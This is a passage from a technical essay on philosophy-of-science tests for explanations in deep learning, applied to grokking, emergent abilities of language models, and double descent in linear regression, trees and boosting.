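The quantity used as the explanation needs the same check. Jeffares and van der Schaar plotted the total number of primes, which depends on both the parameters' values and how many parameters there are. Plotting primes as a share of all parameters would separate the two. The count also depends on an arbitrary scale, because multiplying every weight by ten before rounding would give different primes for the same network.

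### Content: what would the claim forbid?

Before collecting more data, a researcher should be able to name a result that would count against the claim. No result would count against a relabelling such as "grokking is a kind of delayed learning". The claim that grokking and epoch-wise double descent have the same cause starts to become testable once its author names a training setting that should shift both and says in which direction.

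Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis shows how a theory can seem to pass this test without doing so. A Freudian can attribute one man's pushing a child into the water to drown it to repression, and another man's jumping in to save a child to sublimation, so neither act could have counted against the theory. An account of grokking as a contest between two processes runs the same risk. Its proponents can attribute a sudden rise in test accuracy to one process overtaking the other quickly, and a gradual rise to the same process doing so slowly. The account rules out some results only if researchers can measure the strength of each process without looking at the test curve.

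The prime-number theory is falsifiable. It rules out a network whose test accuracy jumps while the density of primes stays level, and anyone can look for such a network. Falsifiability is therefore too weak a test, since even a silly theory can pass it.

### Prediction: did it yield a result not used to build it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an older definition, by which a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. The philosopher John Worrall thinks the timing does not matter. Astronomers knew of the planets' apparent backward motion long before Copernicus, but it still supports his system, which produces it without a tailored assumption. By this standard, old experiments can support an account of grokking if nobody adjusted the account to fit them.

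It is hard to tell afterwards whether a researcher chose an explanation because it fit the results. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) observes that most deep learning research is exploratory, meaning researchers start from a reproducible result and look for patterns instead of testing a stated prediction. Several explanations can then fit the same behaviour. Someone who compares fifty quantities with a test curve will probably find one that follows it, and readers may never hear about the other forty-nine. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers record a hypothesis and a planned analysis before running the experiment.

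A prediction should also do more than repeat a known result in a nearly identical case. In Lakatos's example, someone who knows that swan A is white makes no progress by finding that swan B is white too. Repeating a grokking run with modulus 89 instead of 97 is similar. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much harder test for theories of scaling laws. These laws are power laws, and a good theory should predict their exponents, which determine how fast loss falls, before anyone measures them. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.

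An existing result is a problem for the prime-number theory. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on data other than arithmetic by starting the network with unusually large weights. If weight decay then shrinks those weights, the prime count will most likely fall or stay at zero while test accuracy rises.

### Intervention: does changing the supposed cause change the effect?

This is Woodward's requirement, and in practice it is hard to change only one thing. Suppose a researcher attributes grokking to a falling weight norm, raises the weight decay, and finds that grokking comes earlier. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but it also changes which solutions the network can settle on and how quickly it moves toward them. Any of these changes could be responsible. The evidence is better if the researcher also changes the norm in some other way and gets the same effect, or keeps the norm from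 falling and finds that grokking no longer occurs.

An experimenter can test the role of the primes by rescaling a network's weights. Many networks use units that output the sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. The experimenter can multiply all the weights into such a unit by ten, along with its bias (a constant that the unit adds to the sum), and divide the weights out of it by ten. The network then gives exactly the same answers, so its test accuracy cannot change. The number of prime-valued weights usually does change, so it does not determine the accuracy.

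### Rivals: does the evidence favour it over other accounts?

If two accounts predict the same evidence, that evidence cannot help anyone choose between them. Popper admired Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 solar eclipse because general relativity and Newton's mechanics predicted that the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars by different amounts, so at least one theory had to be wrong. Lakatos went further and held that scientists refute a theory only when they have a better one, which must account for the old theory's successes and predict something new.

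Explanations in deep learning can also conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups whose explanations of how networks solve the same algorithmic task both appeared valid but contradicted each other. An author who compares an explanation only with the possibility that there is no pattern will never discover such a conflict. Looking for an experiment where the explanation and its strongest competitor predict different results is more informative.

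A rival to the prime-number theory is that the count of weights that round to a prime merely reflects the size of the weights. If so, a count of weights that round to 4, 6, 8 or 9 should track test performance similarly. The theory also fails a criterion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary without making it worse. Replacing "prime" with "greater than one" gives a simpler theory that should fit about as well. But Jeffares and van der Schaar warn that the weight-size explanation may also provide little insight beyond these experiments.

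### Scope: does it hold in the setting where it will be used?

Jeffares and van der Schaar ask researchers to identify the simplest and most complex settings in which a phenomenon appears, and how artificial the conditions must be. A claim about two-layer transformers can be correct but of little use for understanding a commercial language model. More examples from small networks may make the claim look general without testing it on anything closer to that model.

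Nguyen compares deep learning with physics, where the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. Few theories of deep learning extend so far beyond the conditions in which researchers developed them. Scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks are two exceptions. Simon and colleagues describe how the theory of wide networks led to a way of setting up networks so that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, stays nearly constant as the layers widen. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory strictly concerns infinite width, and it does not fully explain how well this method works at practical widths.

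The prime-number theory has very little scope. In a network whose weights all stay below 1.5, the count stays at zero throughout training, however much the network learns.

### Sorting a claim by its answers

The answers show which kind of reduction a claim amounts to.

| Kind of reduction | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | The claim forbids nothing that the original description allowed. |
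| Dissolution | The puzzle disappears under another reasonable metric or axis, and the claim correctly predicts which choices bring it back. |
| Unification | An account fitted to one phenomenon correctly predicts results about the other, and does better than separate accounts of each. |
| Mechanism | Changing particular parts or interactions changes the effect as the claim says, in a way that rival accounts do not predict. |

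A claim can belong to more than one of the last three kinds, and it can pass some tests while failing others. A derivation may correctly predict the position of a double descent peak even though nobody has intervened on the cause it proposes. Researchers may find a real mechanism in a small transformer and then fail to find it in a language model. A total score would hide these differences, so it is better to report the result of each test separately.

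Some claims belong to none of the four kinds. The prime-number theory, for example, rules out some outcomes, so it is not a relabelling. The mechanism it proposes is false, although the correlation behind it is real.

Running the tests in this order saves effort. The measurement and content tests need little more than existing data and careful reading, while a good intervention may take months, so there is no point in designing one for a claim that is consistent with every possible result.

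### Explanatory virtues and the mechanics of learning

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework is for mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for causal explanations of what happens inside trained networks. They draw on four sources for the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true: Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, Deutsch's work, and the view that explanations should appeal to general laws. They require an explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a continuous chain of causes. Among explanations that meet both conditions, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

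They also define many of these properties mathematically. For an explanation E, accuracy is the probability of the known data if E is true, and fruitfulness is the probability of data that were unavailable when someone devised E. An explanation is hard to vary if small edits cannot increase

log Pr(known data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is a measure of E's complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that can generate it. The second term penalizes an edit that improves the fit only by adding complications.

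Another of their measures, co-explanation, captures how well E accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each alone. For two observations it is

log [ Pr(x₁ & x₂ | E) / (Pr(x₁ | E) × Pr(x₂ | E)) ],

which, unlike Myrvold's measure of unification, does not subtract the information that the two would give about each other without E. An explanation can therefore score well on co-explanation merely because its two observations would have gone together anyway.

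The six tests leave out simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Jeffares and van der Schaar, consider a record of every calculation a network performs. Such a record is accurate, causal and falsifiable, and the same arithmetic would give the outcome of any intervention. It could pass most of the tests, but it is as complicated as the network and provides no general principle. Anyone applying the tests should therefore also count the assumptions a claim needs, as Friedman's account requires.

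Simon and colleagues set standards for a whole theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics. It should be fundamental, starting from a basic description of how networks train, and mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements. It should be predictive, supported by simple, repeatable measurements, and comprehensive enough to describe training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

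The table sets the closest equivalents of the six tests side by side.

| Test | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Simon and colleagues | Checklist of Jeffares and van der Schaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent | Control for the choice of metric |
| Content | Falsifiability, precision | Mathematical | State a falsifiable hypothesis |
| Prediction | Fruitfulness | Predictive | Make predictions beyond the original setup |
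| Intervention | Causal chain | No direct equivalent | Control for confounding factors |
| Rivals | Simplicity, being hard to vary | No direct equivalent | Reconcile findings with earlier work |
| Scope | Appeal to general laws | Humble | Check transfer across architectures and tasks |

Only the checklist mentions the choice of metric, although that choice can remove the need for an explanation altogether.

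### Whether an explanation must be useful

Jeffares and van der Schaar would add practical utility as a further standard. They argue that two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps people build better systems, and that researchers should prefer to work on that one. Their definition of utility includes benefits to society as well as better performance.

They consider three objections. The first is that some research needs no purpose beyond curiosity. They reply that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually, and cite a survey in which 96% of machine learning papers appealed to performance and more than half to real-world use. This shows what researchers say they value, but not that they are right to value it. The second objection is that many researchers already think this way. They reply that published papers seldom reflect it. The third is that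 nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies routinely rely on such estimates.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's own history of the field lends some support to the last objection. They say that much of the practical value of work on these phenomena came from by-products rather than from resolving the phenomena, and by-products are especially hard to forecast. Simon and colleagues also want theory to be useful in the end, but they advise newcomers to "seek understanding on its own terms" when no application follows naturally. They think adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper usually dilutes the science and hardly affects practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar instead want utility to shape a project throughout.

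Usefulness is a reasonable guide to which puzzles deserve attention, but it is poor evidence that an explanation is true, because engineers can get good results from a rule whose explanation is wrong. A claim therefore passes the scope test if it holds where someone will use it, regardless of how much they will gain.

The two groups also disagree about what it would mean if a general theory of learning failed on grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar think such extreme cases can provide counterexamples that force researchers to improve the theory. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted settings, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. Both positions are defensible, but the second avoids Popper's complaint only if its proponents say where the theory applies before they see it fail.

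## Checking the metric, with emergent abilities as the case

The measurement test works well for emergent abilities because a researcher can keep a model's answers fixed and change only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this in 2023, after working out how all-or-nothing scoring could make steady improvement look sudden.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law, (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so this probability is

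p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly toward 1. Suppose also that an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of credit is p^L. Real errors are not independent, but the approximation gives curves of the right shape.

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two scores for a ten-token answer.

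| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes three errors instead of five, and its exact-match score hardly changes. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the model makes only one fewer error, but the score triples.

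Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.5, about one answer in a thousand is entirely right, so a model tested on 100 questions has a 91% chance of scoring zero and seeming to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree. Testing only a few large models makes the later rise look more abrupt, because it leaves out the points where the score is climbing.

### Tests on language and image models

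Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models got larger, exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but token edit distance improved steadily on the same outputs. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This last result is the best evidence of the three because it concerns the size of the effect as well as its direction.

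They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. If jumps belonged to particular tasks and models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. But at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of them. In a list Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% of the jumps came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

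That percentage would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, so a further test matters more. The researchers took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA had jumped and replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. Chance may also have produced some of the published cases, because 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give 88,000 combinations to search.

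Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when scored by average error. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to emerge. The same thing happened with transformers that classify handwritten characters when a set counted as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly, and with convolutional networks on handwritten digits. So the account correctly predicts which metrics reproduce the puzzle, as a dissolution should. The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that a metric did so in every language model.

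### What the metric leaves unexplained

The paper limits its conclusion to "some previously claimed emergent abilities" and allows that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim.

The starting assumption has a gap, because scaling laws describe loss averaged over a large body of text, and that average can fall smoothly even if the loss on four-digit sums doesn't. The GPT-3 results can't settle this, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one. A sudden change in p anywhere between them would look like an ordinary steep segment of the curve.

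Another gap concerns what people need from a model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome people care about is all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs ten correct tokens, the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 in the table is real, even though the model made only one error to begin with. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs all ten tokens to be correct can still use their account to track p in smaller models and estimate when p^L will become large.

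### Thresholds in the loss

Some abilities still start to improve late under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting its training text, instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

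Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, while scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were two exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, and the threshold remained.

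The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was not learning. Consider a model that ignores the questions and always puts all its probability on option A. If each of four options is right equally often, its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, the score drops to 0.75, although the model still can't tell which answer is right. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing. They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and found that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. To get this result, they had to assume that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options.

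So a continuous metric can hide a threshold, just as a discontinuous one can create a jump. However, Du and colleagues found a bend rather than a jump, with scores rising gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharper breaks that appear together in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary. These breaks occur during training, so they are only indirect evidence about jumps that occur as models get larger.

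The loss threshold is a modest unification. It replaces separate thresholds in model size, data and computing power with one, which a scaling law can convert back into a size. But nobody knows why these four benchmarks share a threshold near 2.2, though Du and colleagues suggest that they are harder than the rest. The number also depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it does not apply to other model families.

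### Many small skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the jump to the network itself, as does the circuit-competition account of Huang and colleagues. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. How often each quantum is needed follows a power law, with the k-th most common one mattering for a fraction of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is now a positive number.

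A smooth scaling law follows. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a wherever the text calls for it. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on text that needs any of the others. Adding up k^−(α+1) for all k above n gives approximately n^−α/α, so the average loss is

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)),

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies sum to 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss above the floor a falls as size to the power −α. Each skill arrives suddenly, but the average over a great many skills is smooth.

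Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. For each one, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law. Total loss fell smoothly with more parameters, data or training steps, while the network learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. So the mechanism works on data designed to have the structure the theory assumes.

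The evidence from real text is weaker. In the Pythia models, a public family of language models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. According to the theory, a network would then need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the part of its loss that it can still remove. The theory also predicts from this exponent that a plot of quantum frequency against rank on logarithmic axes will have a slope of −1.08. To test this, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each would change the smallest model's parameters, and treated each group as a quantum. They measured a slope of −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the prediction but also with many other slopes.

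The theory also has trouble with the content test. Loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to those tokens depending on several quanta. If a sharp curve means one quantum and a smooth curve means many, the theory can fit any curve unless researchers can count the quanta independently. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of frequencies that they had to assume, but it also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which weakens another of the theory's assumptions.

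The metric account and the quantization model can both be right about different abilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For single tokens, the metric account predicts that loss falls smoothly with model size, while the quantization model predicts some sudden drops. Michaud and colleagues found such drops, but they had only one training run at each size and could not rule out noise.

### The same model, trained many times

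In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small transformers, using hundreds of random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

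As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, will see a jump at the first size where the run happens to succeed. Some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. The models also had a true minimum size, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

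The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact match did not create the split. The model size at which performance jumps in a single run also doesn't show how large a model must be to have the ability.

Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values and continuing training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above. The loss also split into two groups. But the models near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format,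 so we can't conclude much from this result about whether knowledge or reasoning appears suddenly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside the network. In ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different times for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. It appeared as particular patterns formed in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. In one such pattern, one head attends to the previous token while another finds the token to copy.

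They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the ability appeared into the checkpoint just before, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier network could already use the patterns but had not yet learned to produce them. In an artificial task, nudging attention toward the correct inputs made learning smooth and almost immediate. These interventions are much better evidence for a mechanism than a matching curve, but they cover only a few simple abilities in models of at most 410 million parameters. The researchers also selected the heads by how much copying them helped on the same prompt used for the test.

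### Forecasting scores that have begun to rise

Wei and colleagues held that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If one of these accounts is right about the source of the jumps, it should help people predict these abilities. Prediction is easier once some models score above chance. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate, a continuous measure of the kind that proponents of the metric account recommend.

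Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast accuracy directly from training compute, C, with the formula

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where they fit A and α separately for each benchmark and first rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues' model leads to the same form if compute takes the place of size. When accuracy is p^L, its logarithm is L times the logarithm of p, so longer answers only make A larger. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their curves, which makes the agreement some support for the metric account.

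The method was tested on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. Across 12 benchmarks, the error averaged 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K. The fit leaves out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy, so the method predicts how an ability will grow after it has appeared.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, or was too noisy to show a trend. Small changes in procedure also mattered. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments but a clean one in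 those of Krajewski and colleagues, probably in part because they trained all their models with a consistent recipe.

By early 2026, forecasters could improve on such formulas without explaining the abilities they were predicting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on model families that were not in its training data. Accurate forecasts are therefore not enough to show that someone understands why abilities appear.

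### Forecasting abilities that have not appeared

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear from only models that still scored near chance. Finetuning, which is further training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear earlier. They finetuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and recorded the pretraining loss at which improvement began. They then fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

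On all four benchmarks Snell and colleagues tried, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the point where larger models began to improve. They repeated the fit with weaker checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. The forecasts stayed accurate up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on the other two. The method measures progress by loss, as Du and colleagues proposed, so the loss threshold has proved useful even though nobody can explain it. Snell and colleagues also don't know why finetuning moves the threshold.

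They also forecast that models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they could not test this forecast. Another method, based on the quantization model, would be to estimate how often the training text requires a skill, but Michaud and colleagues did not try it.

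Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when an ability will appear within a single training run. The ability is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Induction depends on an attention head that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in seed, ranking the runs by when this head formed gave almost the same order as ranking them by when induction appeared (rank correlation 0.977). The head's formation gave 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

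Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it in new settings. The predicted interval contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without repetition, and trained 10 models that could not learn induction. The previous-token head still formed in all 10, so the rule wrongly predicted induction each time. These false alarms disappeared when he also required early signs of copying. The head is therefore necessary to the mechanism but not sufficient, which he could not have learned from a correlation of 0.977.

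Changing the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per step) changed the length of the warning by a factor of about 2.3. Howe found that a ratio worked better than a fixed number of steps. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this rule passed its own blind test in 5 of 5 runs. All these forecasts concern small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already knew. To forecast a dangerous ability in a commercial model, someone would first have to identify the parts of that ability that form early.

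Even the simpler extrapolations are hard to check for the most capable models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) was meant to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the evidence. Few records link a system's computing power to its scores, new versions of a benchmark do not always keep the old scale, and much of the data comes from a few sources. A revised test, like an all-or-nothing score, may therefore create an apparent jump between two commercial models.

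## Checking the axis, with double descent as the case

Changing the metric can make a jump in ability disappear, and changing the horizontal axis might do the same to double descent. Belkin and colleagues plotted test error against the number of parameters, which assumes that more parameters make a more complex model. If that assumption is wrong, the second descent may not conflict with the textbook U-shaped curve. Linear regression is the place to start, because researchers can calculate where the peak comes from in that case.

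### Why error peaks where a model can only just fit its data

Linear regression predicts an output by multiplying each input feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. The coefficients are the model's parameters. Suppose there is one feature, one training example and a true coefficient of 2. If the feature's value is 0.1, the output should be 0.2, but noise adds 0.5, so the recorded output is 0.7. The only coefficient that fits is 0.7/0.1 = 7. It is off by 5 because the fit divides the noise by 0.1, making it ten times larger.

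With one coefficient and many noisy examples, no value fits every example exactly. The best fit averages over the examples, so much of the noise cancels out.

The same thing happens with 200 features and 200 examples. There is generally just one exact fit, so nothing averages out the noise. There is also nearly always some combination of features that barely varies across the training examples, and the fit divides the noise by that small variation. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analysed this mathematically. When all features vary equally and independently, the test error due to noise is

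(σ²/n) × (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + …),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples, and each s measures how much the training inputs vary in one direction. The sum leaves out directions in which they do not vary at all. A single s close to zero makes the sum enormous.

### Why the smallest-norm solution then improves

If the single example also has a second feature, with a value of 1 and no real effect on the output, many pairs of coefficients fit exactly. The pair with the smallest norm is about 0.07 and 0.69. The noise now shifts the coefficients by a total distance of about 0.5 instead of 5. With 100 features of that size, it would shift them by only about 0.05, because the fit spreads the same noise over many coefficients. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the smallest-norm solution without an explicit constraint.

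There is a price. The true coefficient of the first feature is 2, and the fit has put it at 0.07, so most of the signal has gone to the wrong feature. Hastie and colleagues calculated how the two effects balance for large data sets. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients. Then

error = σ²γ / (1 − γ) if γ is below 1, and

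error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) if γ is above 1.

The table applies these formulas to 200 examples with σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The last column adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, at the best strength for each row. Its values follow from a formula in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020).

| Features | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total error | Total with the best ridge penalty |
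|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 180 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | No finite limit | 0 | No finite limit | 1.8 |
| 220 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The second descent here is shallow. Every feature matters a little and the total signal is fixed, so each added feature spreads the signal more thinly and makes the task harder. With 2,000 features, the model does hardly better than one that always predicts zero, whose error is 5. If the features are instead noisy views of a few hidden quantities, error can keep falling as features are added, and the largest models are the best. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

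According to the formula, the peak should vanish without noise, but information that a model lacks also acts as noise. In the version of the problem that Nakkiran and colleagues study, a model sees only part of the input, and the signal in the unseen part adds to σ². This may be why they found a peak in image classifiers even without deliberately mislabelling any images. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, also found that noisy data strongly influence whether deep networks show double descent.

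For linear regression, the derivation gives the position of the peak, its dependence on noise and the shape of the curve on both sides, and simulations with 200 examples agree with it. Its link to neural networks is less direct because, as Hastie and colleagues point out, a network behaves like a linear model only in lazy training, when its weights barely move, whereas networks usually learn their features. In late 2026, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* still described a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks as elusive.

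### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues re-examined the experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent outside neural networks. Trees are the simplest case. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree by allowing more leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so once the tree reached full size, they added parameters by averaging the predictions of more and more trees.

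Curth and colleagues varied these two quantities separately. Adding leaves while the number of trees was fixed gave an error curve that was U-shaped or that fell and levelled off. Adding trees of a fixed size only reduced the error. If the second descent comes from the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, switching earlier should move the peak, and it did. An early enough switch removed the peak. The boosting experiment similarly switched from adding rounds of boosting to averaging several boosted models.

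Curth and colleagues proved that the smallest-norm solution in linear regression is equivalent to a two-step procedure. With n examples and more than n features, the procedure first combines all the features into n new ones, without using the outputs, and then fits n coefficients to them. Adding features therefore has two different effects. It increases the number of fitted coefficients until there are n features, and after that it only improves the combinations.

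The two quantities can again be varied separately. Fitting more combinations produces a U-shaped error curve, while adding features to a fixed number of combinations makes the error fall and level off. By alternating between these two changes, Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks. They also produced a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly, which shows that an exact fit does not cause the descent.

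For trees and boosting, the argument successfully dissolves the puzzle. It lets us predict which choices create the peak, and someone who knows about the switch has no reason to expect a single U. It dissolves less of the puzzle for linear regression, where the switch follows from the smallest-norm solution rather than a plotting decision, so anyone who keeps adding features will run into the peak. A model with 200 features and 200 examples also predicts just as badly whichever axis is used. Here the argument complements the calculation by Hastie and colleagues, because extra features improve the combinations partly by removing directions with little variation.

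Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks. Widening every layer of a network involves no obvious switch, and they leave the search for a hidden one to future work.

### Effective parameters as the axis

They also looked for a better measure of complexity than the number of parameters. All the models in their study predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate a model's effective number of parameters, they square the weights for each input and add them up, average the result over a set of inputs, and multiply by n, the number of training examples. If a model copies the label of the nearest training example, the squared weights sum to 1, so it has n effective parameters. If it averages the ten nearest labels, each weight is 0.1 and the squared weights sum to 0.1, so it has n/10.

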